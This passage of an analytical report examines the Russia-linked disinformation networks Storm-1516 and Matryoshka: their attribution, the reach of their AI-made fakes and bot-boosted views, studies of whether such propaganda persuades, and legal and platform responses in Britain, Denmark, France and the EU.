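Viginum was more cautious in 2025. It called Khoroshenky a "potential" officer of Unit 29155 in its English summary and could not confirm that CGE was directly involved. The French foreign ministry nevertheless said in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) that Russia had created Storm-1516 as part of its information war. By April 2026, The Economist was reporting that Viginum believed the GRU was running the operation.

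Ukrainian intelligence told Bloomberg that Unit 29155 had paid for the network's servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in blaming the GRU, so its claim needs support from other sources. The two summaries of the investigation differ on Khoroshenky's job. Meduza writes that he coordinates Storm-1516, while The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* describes him as the link between Storm-1516 and the hacker group Ember Bear.

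Dougan's files connect him to CGE and to payments from the alleged GRU officer, without relying on a government's word. But the payment records that Hock describes are from 2022 and 2023, mostly before Storm-1516 appeared, and the identification of the sender as a GRU officer comes from other reporting. The GRU therefore very probably funded Dougan's websites, though it is less clear how closely it directs Storm-1516 today.

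### The Presidential Administration and the leaked messages

Two unnamed European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, directs Russia's information war against the West. That would put a civilian office in charge of a network with military funding.

The best public evidence for the office's involvement is a leak from the Social Design Agency. The Gnida Project analysed messages from an internal chat server used by Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. Zakharova sent reports on two campaigns to a contact code-named "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations. One campaign claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Zelensky of corruption.

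The Gnida Project had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516. It concludes that the network's own team wrote the reports, and that Zakharova at least coordinates with that team. The reports mention "counterparties" who spread the stories, which fits the evidence of paid influencers.

Another message contained a plan to embarrass Norway over an internet governance conference near Oslo in June 2025, which Russia had wanted to host. The suggested stories were about visas and accommodation. That month Storm-1516 instead invented an environmental disaster in a river near the venue. The target and timing match the plan, but because the story changed, it is unclear whether the network was carrying out this plan or a later one.

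The Gnida Project also thinks "Edward Bernays" is very likely connected to the GRU, because he and Zakharova discussed the kind of sabotage in Western countries that GRU officers have reportedly organised. If so, the messages would show the military and civilian sides working together. The GRU connection is a reasonable guess, but nobody has publicly identified the contact.

The Gnida Project believes the server was probably used by the whole system of foreign propaganda under the Presidential Administration, so the leak does not establish that Storm-1516 is a project of the Social Design Agency. Zakharova's office may receive reports from several contractors, including whoever runs Matryoshka, even if those contractors share no staff or methods.

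### More stories and new targets in 2026

Bloomberg has counted more than 190 invented stories from Storm-1516 since August 2023. More than 40 per cent were about Ukraine and another third about elections elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2026, the network produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, and by late March new material was appearing almost daily.

Storm-1516 has shifted its targets as countries' support for Ukraine has changed. NewsGuard found 11 false claims about the United States in 2024 but only one in 2025, after American aid had almost stopped. Claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 30. Individual stories also tend to appear after statements of support for Kyiv, although Macron makes such statements so often that some stories would follow one by chance.

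Storm-1516 produced several dozen items about Hungary's election in April 2026. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) identifies invented news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and a group of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. The campaign attacked the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, who won the election.

At least seven of the same marketing accounts then spread stories about Armenia, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*. DFRLab studied 45 campaigns between June 2025 and June 2026, most of them against Pashinyan and his government. To find coordinated accounts, it gave each word or pair of words in a post a weight,

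w = f × log(N/n),

where f is how often the term occurs in the post, N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more. It then compared posts by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 for identical posts and 0 for posts with no terms in common. Six accounts repeatedly scored above 0.75, posting nearly the same messages in between eight and twelve campaigns. People writing about the same event will share some vocabulary, but that is a poor explanation for so many near-copies.

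In a sample of 15 of the campaigns, 91 per cent of the posts were in English, and only two campaigns included any Armenian. DFRLab concludes that the main aim was to change how foreigners saw Armenia. But some of the network's websites published in Armenian, and a few articles contained Russian words with Armenian endings, which looks like unchecked machine translation.

The network moved on to the Baltic states that summer. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories between 30 July and 17 August, meant to weaken confidence in the three countries' ability to defend themselves and help Ukraine. The operators again copied the websites and logos of respected media. They also tried to stir up voters before September's state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, at about the same time as Matryoshka's German campaign.

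## How far the videos reach and whether they change opinions

Nobody has published a view count for the Alan Read video, so estimates of its audience have to rely on Matryoshka's other videos. Few real people seem to watch most of them. Storm-1516's stories spread much more widely, but there is little direct evidence that either network changes opinions.

### Four measures of success

A view means only that a post appeared on a screen or that software simulated this. Organic engagement means views, likes, shares and comments from real users acting on their own. The share of discussion is the proportion of posts about a subject that mention a particular story. A change of belief is the difference between what people think after a fake reaches them and what they would have thought without it.

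An operation can attract views or discussion without changing anyone's opinion. Bots can generate all of a video's views, and people can argue about a story for days without believing it.

Huet and colleagues counted views of Storm-1516's stories. ISD compared the views, likes and comments on Matryoshka's posts to judge how much of the engagement was organic. In *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026), Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured Storm-1516's share of discussion. Measuring belief generally requires a survey or an experiment, and researchers have done few of these with material from either network.

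### One success in 135

In ISD's sample of 135 Matryoshka items from early 2025, the one clear success was a video falsely claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. A well-known conspiracy account shared it, then other prominent accounts with no link to the operation did too, and it passed 4.2 million views. ISD found that the other posts it reviewed attracted little attention from real users.

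One of the 135 items, or about 0.7 per cent, drew 4.2 million views. An average would be a misleading measure of the items' reach, because those views alone work out to about 31,000 per item even if nobody looked at the other 134. The video reached its audience through people who already had large followings, much as Storm-1516's stories do.

On most of the other posts, a bot network supplied the likes and shares, all within a single minute. By the summer ISD could distinguish two bot networks on X. The accounts in one all reposted in the same minute, while those in the other added one repost a minute for hours. The slower pattern looks less suspicious at a glance, but real readers don't repost at such regular intervals.

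Some of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. An account posing as a Euronews journalist had almost 300,000 views, but ISD thought bots probably generated most of the activity on TikTok as well. On Bluesky, where ISD detected no bots, the posts averaged less than one like each, which may be the best indication of how much interest Matryoshka attracts without paid help.

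### A post with 110,200 views and no comments

In the German campaign of 2026, Maristany de las Casas found a Matryoshka post with 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. The ratio of likes to views is

405 / 110,200 ≈ 0.0037,

or one like for every 272 views. This is low but not damning, since plenty of people read a post without liking it. The absence of comments is much stranger. Suppose that only one real viewer in 10,000 would reply. The post should then have received about 11 comments, and if viewers act independently, the chance of getting none is

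e^(−11.02) ≈ 0.00002,

or roughly one in 60,000. The account could have restricted replies, but that would be an odd choice for an operation that wants attention.

The account had posted nothing else and had two followers, so nearly all of the 110,200 views would have had to come from outside its followers. Another post had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. ISD's analysts tracked the likes on one post and found that all of them arrived in a single spike within the first hour. The simplest explanation is that somebody paid for the views and likes.

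The BBC article about Read reported that some videos in the recent Russia-linked wave had hundreds of thousands of views. For a Matryoshka video, that many views could come from a large audience or a small purchase from a bot supplier. The comments and the follower counts of the accounts that shared the video would help show which.

### Storm-1516's 274 million views

Huet and colleagues counted 274 million views on X for 34 false claims that Storm-1516 made about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026, an average of about 8.1 million per claim. Their figures for shorter periods give nearly the same average.

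| Period | Claims | Views on X | Views per claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–June 2025 | 12 | 97 million | 8.1 million |
| July–December 2025 | 18 | 147 million | 8.2 million |
| January–February 2026 | 4 | 29 million | 7.3 million |

The total grew in the second half of 2025 because the network invented more stories. The average audience for each one hardly changed.

Views varied widely between stories. The forgery about Macron and Jeffrey Epstein drew 20.4 million of the 29 million views in early 2026, while the other three stories averaged about 2.9 million each. (Viginum's much lower figure of 1.1 million, given earlier, was for posts by accounts that were very probably paid.) The Epstein story's views came from 38,000 posts. A story that Chancellor Merz had injured an airport worker with his private plane got 7.8 million views from just 1,410 posts in four days, about ten times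 as many per post. A few large accounts probably accounted for most of the Merz story's views.

The subtitle of NewsGuard's analysis mistakenly refers to "hundreds of millions of viewers". Someone who sees ten posts about a story adds ten views, and France and Germany together have only about 150 million inhabitants. Some of the views may also be fake, since Huet and colleagues list bots among the accounts that spread the stories. But Viginum found no widespread use of bots in the 77 operations it examined, so there is less reason to distrust Storm-1516's numbers than Matryoshka's.

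The two networks' reach also differed in Moldova. Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025), in *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views*, contrast Storm-1516's 17 million views on X with the "modest engagement" Matryoshka had achieved there. Moldova has about 2.4 million people, so many of those views must have been repeat views or come from abroad.

### The Clemson study of Zelensky stories

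In the week after Storm-1516 released a story about Zelensky's supposed luxuries, posts mentioning it made up on average 7.5 per cent of all posts about him on X. The BBC reported this result before the full paper came out in September 2026, along with Darren Linvill's comment that it was "something any marketing company would be proud of".

Warren and colleagues studied 11 invented purchases by Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, which Storm-1516 had publicised between July 2023 and December 2024. For each story they chose distinctive search words, such as "Bugatti" or "Cartier", and counted the posts that contained them and also named Zelensky or Zelenska. Dividing by all posts that named either of them gave the story's share for the week. They then compared the four weeks before each release with the five weeks from the release onwards, using the regression

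y(i,t) = a(i) + B₀W₀ + B₁W₁ + B₂W₂ + B₃W₃ + B₄W₄ + e(i,t).

Here y(i,t) is the share of story i in week t, and a(i) is the story's usual share before its release. W₀ equals 1 in the week of release and 0 otherwise, W₁ does the same for the week after, and so on. The variation that the other terms don't explain is e(i,t). B₀ is the average rise in the week of release, and B₁ to B₄ show how quickly it faded.

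Before the releases, fewer than one post in 1,000 contained the search words. The share rose for all 11 stories, in a few cases to 10 or 20 per cent, and the average then fell to 1 per cent in the second week. Similarly, the stories accounted for over 5 per cent of Google searches about Zelensky in the first week, 2.5 per cent in the second and just under 1 per cent in the third. These figures are a useful check because an influencer paid to post on X has no obvious reason to search Google as well.

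To test whether the new accusation had simply displaced older ones, the researchers had a language model sort 40,000 posts about Zelensky. The share accusing him of corruption, or implying it, rose from 10 to about 17 per cent, so the stories seem to have added to such talk. Unlike the keyword count, this measure excludes fact-checks.

The model made a fair number of mistakes. When two people checked 299 posts by hand, 87 per cent of those it had labelled as accusations were correct, but it had found only 58 per cent of the accusations. A rough correction is

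true share ≈ measured share × 0.87 / 0.58,

which would turn 10 and 17 per cent into about 15 and 25 per cent. This assumes that the model made errors at the same rates before and after each release.

### What 7.5 per cent leaves out

Posts naming Zelensky or his wife averaged about 75,000 a day, so 7.5 per cent of an average week's posts is about 39,000. But the daily number ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000. At the quietest rate, 39,000 posts would make up 37 per cent of a week's total, and at the busiest, 1 per cent. A story released in a slow week can therefore account for a large share of posts without reaching many people.

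The keyword count includes paid influencers, people joking about a story and people pointing out that it was false. It misses posts that described the story in other words or other alphabets. Warren and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound, which is fair for the amount of discussion but not for the amount of support.

The choice of stories also limits the result. The study covers only the 11 stories about luxury purchases, out of at least 65 Storm-1516 stories from the period. A story about a Bugatti is easy to picture and search for, which may not be true of one about a trade agreement. Researchers are also more likely to discover a story that has spread, so the 65 may not include stories that failed completely.

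The regression treats anything unusual in the week of a release as an effect of that release. This matters little for the keyword results, since few other events would make people mention Zelensky and a Bugatti together, but real corruption news could have affected the broader measure. The first-week results remained strongly significant in a permutation test, which suits small samples better than the usual method.

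The study measures what people talked about, not what they believed. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on foreign influence operations found no change in votes or political attitudes. They argue that such research could understate the effect because it compares people who saw an original post with people who did not, and people in the second group may have heard the same story from a friend.

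They also argue that an operation may not need to change beliefs. Legislators pay attention to what their supporters discuss, so a politician who sees a false story everywhere may think voters care about it. JD Vance's use of the yacht story fits part of this argument, since as a senator he cited the false story as a reason to oppose aid to Ukraine. He may well have opposed the aid without it, though.

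Election results don't show whether the videos change opinions either. Péter Magyar won in Hungary despite Storm-1516's campaign against him, but nobody knows how people would have voted without it.

### Whether AI-made propaganda persuades

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used a survey experiment to test articles from DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper that carried the Cartier story. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. Some of the rewritten articles still contained notes from the model, including one saying that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

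The researchers compared the site before and after the change. Survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones and the site no less credible. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier period before the change. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else had changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

The study compares AI-assisted propaganda with propaganda copied from partisan outlets, so it does not show that either kind changes votes. Participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, whereas most people online would never have opened the site. But GPT-3 is now very old, and current models may write more persuasively.

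The experiment also concerns text from a site linked to Storm-1516, and no comparable test of Matryoshka's cloned professors appears to be public. The listening studies described earlier show that people often mistake a voice clone for the real person, but a viewer could believe that Read gave the speech and still disagree with it.

A proper test would show some people the doctored clip, others the original reel and others the false script as plain text, and then ask all of them about Macron and the European Union. It would need a lot of participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

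n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the difference between two groups' average opinions divided by the ordinary spread of opinion. A single short clip could hardly have a large effect, and for d = 0.05 the formula gives about 6,300 people per group. A smaller study that found no effect would therefore say little about small ones, which could still matter if a clip reached millions.

### Followers matter more than AI

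Producing 2.4 times as many articles does not increase readership by the same factor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network best known for its Telegram channel, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one of them, and the tweets' view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

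The account that posted the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the least-viewed one had 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The sample is only six tweets, all written by AI, so the comparison can't show whether people would have written better ones. It does show that a tweet doesn't attract an audience just because AI wrote it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its conclusion about followers, although the view counts and follower numbers came from X.

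Rybar is separate from both Matryoshka and Storm-1516, but the finding fits what researchers have seen of each. The account that has posted the most Storm-1516 stories, Johnny Midnight, has more than 630,000 followers, according to Meduza. Matryoshka's post with 110,200 views came from an account with two followers. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on another Russia-linked operation, which used AI-generated posts and a website with copied or misattributed academic material. Its audiences seemed fairly small, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia's Information War Against the West* (2026).

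### Alarm and scepticism

Some security experts nevertheless expect AI to transform propaganda. Chris Kremidas-Courtney, a defence analyst at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, told the BBC that AI systems could generate "persuasion at scale, for pennies" and called this a revolution in political influence. The Straits Times reported that the MI6 chief, Blaise Metreweli, speaking in Doha on 5 December 2026, predicted more "cognitive warfare". She said Russia would dramatically increase its misinformation budget and AI would make it possible to manipulate people individually on a large scale.

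ISD, by contrast, concluded in July 2025 that Matryoshka rarely influenced real audiences. It also saw a growing gap between the resources spent on the operation and the results. ISD's 2026 investigation again found little organic interaction.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two networks as one. The figures of 274 million views and 7.5 per cent of discussion are for Storm-1516, while ISD was writing about Matryoshka. NewsGuard, which supplied the 274 million figure, agrees that Matryoshka's videos usually spread far less. The BBC article covers both networks, so a hurried reader could easily think the 7.5 per cent figure applies to videos like Read's.

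There is still disagreement about what effect cheap video production will have. Kremidas-Courtney is right that a convincing video now costs very little to make, but persuasion also requires people to watch it and be moved by it. Storm-1516 pays influencers to get its videos watched, which suggests that its operators don't expect AI to provide an audience.

Metreweli was predicting personalised manipulation in the future, so studies of 2025 can't refute her. But her prediction doesn't describe Matryoshka's present methods, since the operation posts the same English-language material for several countries. Her example was the invented call between Macron and Burnham. Meanwhile in Ukraine points out that nobody has shown that AI produced the transcript. It began as an anonymous post in Japanese on 1 December, and within three days Russian state media had amplified it and Moscow had summoned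 the French and British ambassadors. The transcript was only plain text, and it had this effect because the Russian government chose to treat it as real.

### Harm without an audience

A deepfake can harm the person it imitates even if hardly anyone watches it. Read told the BBC that the video was "awful to listen to". ISD warns that academics whose cloned voices praise terrorists, criticise vaccines or attack politicians could face threats or trouble at work. Ten views could be enough to cause such problems if the viewers include a head of department, a member of a funding committee or an angry stranger who has the professor's email address.

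ISD describes these as risks and does not report that any of the academics lost a job or a grant. Read's clear denial and the BBC's coverage probably protect him fairly well. A lecturer whose deepfake gets no news coverage has no such public record. Most of the early 2025 posts were still online when ISD checked.

More than three-quarters of the organisations that Matryoshka impersonated in early 2025 were media outlets, universities or police forces. ISD thinks people may take police warnings less seriously once they associate a force's logo with false reports, and a university's real videos could lose credibility in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened. One clip with few viewers is unlikely to change how the public sees King's College London, but hundreds of clips, or repeated news reports that such clips exist, might.

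Storm-1516 causes similar trouble for journalists. Huet and colleagues found that it has put the names of eight French journalists on false stories since June 2025, in addition to Victor Cousin, whose name appeared on the Epstein forgery. An airport manager, the chancellor's press office and the owner of the Daily Mail all had to answer questions about an invented accident involving Merz's plane.

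The time taken from fact-checkers is the easiest of these effects to estimate. If all 269 posts in Matryoshka's German campaign had tagged 16 media organisations, as one did, and each organisation had spent five minutes on each tag, the total would be about 360 working hours. Many newsrooms surely ignored the tags, but some investigated the accusations, each of which the operation had made in one sentence and a short video. According to Maristany de las Casas, the German broadcaster ZDF contacted the authorities about the accusations against a Die Linke candidate and confirmed that there were no proceedings.

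### Whether to report on the fakes

Researchers disagree about how much coverage to give Matryoshka, because the operation seeks it. In July 2025 ISD said it would recommend reporting on the operation only if a post gained notable organic engagement, the tactics changed, or a large dataset revealed patterns that could help platforms and users detect the fakes. It argued that frequent reports on a weak operation can make it look powerful, show its material to new people and make the public less trusting in general.

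Warren and colleagues share part of this concern, although they found that Storm-1516 had a substantial effect. They cite other researchers, who warn that fixating on foreign disinformation encourages a "conspiratorial outlook", in which people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as a mouthpiece for foreign spies.

The trade-off depends heavily on how far a fake has already spread. Let V be the number of people who would see it anyway, b the share of them who would believe it, and c the share of those believers whom a news article would reach and correct. Let A be the number of readers who hear of the fake only through the article, and m the share of them who later remember the claim as true. The article reduces the number of people who are misled if

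V × b × c > A × m.

Suppose b is 20 per cent, c is 10 per cent, and one in 1,000 of the article's 500,000 new readers misremembers it. The article misleads 500 people. It corrects only 20 if the fake had 1,000 real viewers, but 20,000 if the fake had a million. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why silence can make sense for a typical Matryoshka video and much less sense for a Storm-1516 story that has already reached millions of screens.

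The inequality leaves out several good reasons to publish. ISD says that people and organisations should know when someone impersonates them and be able to respond as they see fit. Platforms need examples to find copies of a video, and outside researchers can't check an attribution if the evidence stays private. Readers who learn how the fake professor videos work may also recognise later ones, whatever their topic.

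ISD itself published a long investigation of Matryoshka's German campaign in September 2026, despite finding little organic engagement. Maristany de las Casas writes that exposure can help audiences resist the operation's tactics but can also publicise its stories and impress its funders. ISD tries to limit these risks by concentrating on the misspelled names, recycled videos and bought views, which would do little to impress a funder.

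The BBC took a similar approach to Read's video in one respect: it explained how the fake was made and let him disown it. But it also quoted the line about the Titanic, which more people may now know from the BBC than from the video.

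## What platforms, laws and sanctions do about such videos

Someone in Alan Read's position can respond most quickly by reporting the post to the platform. Read had sometimes reported other deepfakes in his feed before he found the one of himself, according to the BBC. Reporting is free, and the platform can act without knowing who made the video, because its rules usually ban impersonation and fake accounts. But a report normally covers only one post, and the person in the video may never see the copies.

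King's College London may have a stronger copyright claim than Read. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Karttunen, 2026), notes that the people shown in deepfakes rarely own the source material, because copyright in a film usually belongs to whoever made it. The college probably owns the reel and could send the platform a copyright notice about the genuine footage in the doctored version. Such a notice wouldn't work against a fake that contained only Read's voice.

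### Suing over a deepfake

Karttunen lists defamation, data protection and passing off among the existing laws that can apply to deepfakes. All three exist in England, but none suits the Read video very well.

A defamation claimant in England must show that the publication caused serious harm to their reputation, or is likely to, and must normally start the case within a year. The speech insulted Macron, so Read would have to argue that people thought less of him for apparently making it. Colleagues might well have thought less of him, but he would need evidence, and the clip may have had very few viewers. Since February 2026, many people who know about the video have also known that it is fake.

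Data protection law is better suited to the misuse of Read's voice. A recording of his voice is personal data, and a clone that people recognise as his very probably is too. He could demand that whoever controls the data erase it, without having to prove damage to his reputation. An anonymous operator in Russia would ignore the demand. Read could also send it to the platform, which might reply that it is not responsible for what its users upload.

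English law gives people no general right over their own face or voice, but a claim for passing off can protect the custom that a good name brings in. The singer Rihanna used it to stop the clothes chain Topshop selling T-shirts printed with her picture, because buyers might have thought she had approved them. A professor may have goodwill in books and lectures, but the Read video wasn't selling anything. The claim would fit the fake supplement adverts featuring David Taylor-Robinson much better.

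Each of these claims also needs a defendant. An English court can order a platform to disclose information about an account holder, but Matryoshka uses bought and hacked accounts, so the records might identify only a reseller or a previous owner. Even if they identified someone in Moscow, a Russian court would be unlikely to enforce an English judgment. In practice, these laws are mostly useful for supporting requests that a platform remove a video.

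### Denmark's proposed right

Most of the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed in June 2025 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Someone like Read would only have to prove that a video imitated his voice without his consent. He would not have to prove damage, goodwill or who made the video.

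The Danish government had planned for the law to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), a European Commission guide for businesses. No law was in place by then. On 8 October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill and said she hoped it could take effect at the start of 2027, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

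The bill is mainly meant to get platforms to remove fakes quickly. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must explain precisely why the content is illegal. That is hard for a victim who has to argue about reputation or data protection, and much easier if the law requires consent. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, said platforms that ignored such notices could face fines. According to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a note by the Swedish law firm Lindahl, the first draft had no criminal penalty for people who post fakes, and victims would have had to sue them for damages.

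Denmark's 2025 draft copyright amendment, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, also covered foreign nationals, so Read, a British professor, could have relied on it. But Karttunen notes that the rules would apply only on Danish territory, where the largest platforms would block the content. People in London and Paris could still have watched the clip.

Legal scholars have objected that the right Denmark proposes does not belong in copyright law, because copyright protects creative works and a voice is not one. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, call the proposal fundamentally flawed for such reasons. The Danish authorities concede in their notes to the draft that they are not creating a copyright in the strict sense. This matters to lawyers who have to fit the right into European law, but less to a victim who wants a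 video taken down. Karttunen also reports the more practical criticism that existing laws already cover much of the harm and governments should concentrate on enforcing them.

According to IP Helpdesk, France's criminal code makes it a crime to share AI-generated content that uses a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. The Read video would seem to fall under this law, but prosecutors would still have to find the culprit.

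### How much the platforms remove

ISD found that X had removed about 20 per cent of the sampled Matryoshka posts from the first quarter of 2025. In the next quarter, X removed 73 per cent, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed more than 90 per cent. X also seems to have deleted many of the bots that had reposted the material.

About 80% of the operation's posts on X stayed up in the first quarter and 27% in the second, so it would have had to post about three times as much to keep the same number online. ISD suggests that the platforms may have put more effort into investigating the operation, or that its methods may have become so predictable that automatic systems caught them. Software can easily detect bots that all repost in the same minute.

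The removal rates depend on what ISD could collect. Analysts can't sample a post that a platform deletes before they see it, so the true rates may be higher. They could also be lower, because ISD found the accounts by searching for the operation's usual subjects and habits, and a platform's software may catch the same obvious cases. Posts that both missed would be left out of the rates.

ISD doesn't give the time that removal took, which matters as much as the rate. If a platform removes a share r of posts after a time T, and posts have by then had a share F(T) of the views they would ever get, the share of views prevented is

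r × (1 − F(T)).

If X removes 73 per cent of posts, but only after they have had 80 per cent of their views, it prevents about 15 per cent of all views. If it removes the same share after 10 per cent of their views, it prevents about 66 per cent. Bought views and likes tend to arrive within the first hour, but failing to prevent them matters little to the public if no real people were watching.

These figures are from 2025, and the operation stayed on the platforms despite the removals. In the summer of 2026 it posted hundreds of times on X about the German state elections. By then it had also started using stolen accounts on Bluesky. Platforms have to be more careful with stolen accounts, since deleting one also deletes its real owner's posts.

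Removal also depends on the company's choices. TikTok told the BBC that it took down more than 75 covert influence operations worldwide in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed.

### The Online Safety Act and foreign interference

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals with foreign propaganda indirectly and does not treat disinformation as a harm in its own right. It gives platforms special duties about content that amounts to certain serious crimes, including foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023.

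To convict someone of foreign interference, a prosecutor must prove that the person did something the Act prohibits, such as misrepresenting a fact. Using a false identity can be enough. The prosecutor must also prove that the person intended to cause certain effects, or was reckless about causing them, such as interfering with how people take part in British politics or harming the interests of the United Kingdom. Finally, the person must either have acted for a foreign power, and known or had reason to know it, or have meant to benefit one.

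The Read video plainly contains a misrepresentation, because it presents another person's script as his words. An effect on Britain is less obvious, because the speech was about the French president and the European Union. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that it harmed British interests by weakening an ally. The link to a foreign power is the hardest part to prove. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) quotes Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, who said the offence had been hard to use because of the high standard of evidence, "particularly on proving foreign orchestration".

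A platform must treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available to it gives reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the state of mind. That is a somewhat lower test than the BBC describes, in which platforms have to remove material that they can prove to be foreign influence. NewsGuard's judgement that Matryoshka was "likely" behind the Read video could contribute to such an inference, although it would be far too weak for a criminal court. The platform would still have to connect Matryoshka with a foreign power and find the effect on Britain.

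The Act requires platforms to use systems that minimise the time such content stays online and to take it down "swiftly" once they know about it, but it sets no deadline in hours. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid notice. Ofcom, the British regulator, supervises platforms' systems and doesn't rule on individual posts. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

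According to the BBC, the process often takes too long for videos that can go viral within hours. Moderators can more easily remove a Matryoshka post under the platform's own rules, which a fake account with bought likes breaks. They can do so without deciding anything about the Russian state or British interests. The British offence therefore matters more as a threat to platforms that do nothing than as the usual ground for removing a video.

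### The May 2026 elections and the new national centre

British MPs were worried about the weakness of these powers before the May 2026 local elections. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, told them that deepfakes had appeared extensively in elections around the world and there was "no reason to assume Britain would be an exception". He was generalising from other countries and did not describe a particular Russian plan.

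Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, gives some idea of what people in Britain were seeing before the vote. It examined 112 false or misleading items that AI had made or altered, which together had tens of millions of views. The researchers judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, abuse or financial loss, and the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. The sample includes scams and chatbot errors as well as political fakes, so it does not measure Russian activity. It also ends on 31 March 2026, too early to show whether the Commission's warning came true.

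Concern in Britain grew after the elections for other reasons, including press reports that linked riots in Belfast and Southampton to foreign agitation. On 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would set up a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. He accused Russian agencies of copying the branding of 28 British organisations, including universities and the BBC, and said the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information. According to Jennion's article for the British Foreign Policy Group, *Disinformation Goes Local*, Burnham became the first prime minister to acknowledge publicly that Russia had interfered in the debate before the Brexit referendum when he did so in October.

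The Foreign Office, the Treasury, the police and regulators now share the work that the centre would do. Each holds some of the powers that Britain has used against foreign networks, from sanctions to the seizure of web addresses. The Cabinet Office is leading the preparations, but Burnham gave few details. Joe Devanny, a senior lecturer at Read's university, said such a centre could mean anything from new branding for existing work to a significant rethink.

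Williams-Dunning wanted the centre to become an agency that answers to Parliament. She said one of its first tasks would be finding a way to use the foreign interference offence. She noted that Burnham's plan goes further than the French model, since Viginum has no explicit mandate to disrupt operations. Viginum's work is mainly coordination, detection and public attribution. Nobody has explained what disruption would mean in practice. Britain has used offensive hacking against Islamic State's propaganda networks, but Matryoshka posts on American and Chinese-founded platforms that British hackers could hardly attack.

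Other commentators broadly support the idea but doubt the details. Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, calls for quick agreement on the new agency's exact role. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) predicts that the centre will be vital, but calls for Britain to make better use of what it already has.

The centre could help someone like Read most by publicly identifying who was behind a video. Viginum exposed the forgery about Macron and Epstein within days, whereas the only published attribution of the Read video to Matryoshka is one sentence from a private company. An official finding, with evidence, would also give a platform much better grounds to infer foreign interference.

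### The Polexit videos and the Digital Services Act

The European Union focuses more on how a platform manages risk. One example of the difference is the AI-generated videos from December 2025 in which young women called for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU.

The women in the videos did not exist, so a Danish-style right over one's face and voice would have given nobody a claim. It is also legal to argue that Poland should leave the EU. A notice about any one of the clips might therefore have failed, even though somebody had made a set of them to pass off an invented group of young people as real.

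The Digital Services Act places further duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok. They must assess the risks their services pose to public debate and elections, including manipulation of the service through fake accounts, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

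Poland asked the Commission to investigate TikTok over the videos. TikTok later removed the clips and the accounts that posted them. The clips had already gone viral, so their removal does not settle whether TikTok's precautions were good enough under the Act. An investigator would want to know how quickly TikTok noticed the accounts, and whether and why its recommendation system promoted them.

The Polish government says Russia made the videos, but such a case doesn't depend on proving it, because a platform has to guard against coordinated fake accounts whoever runs them. This is an advantage over the British offence, which requires a link to a foreign power. But enforcement is slow, and the Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. The threat of a fine may improve how a platform prepares for the next campaign, but it can't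 stop a video that is already spreading.

### The duty to label deepfakes

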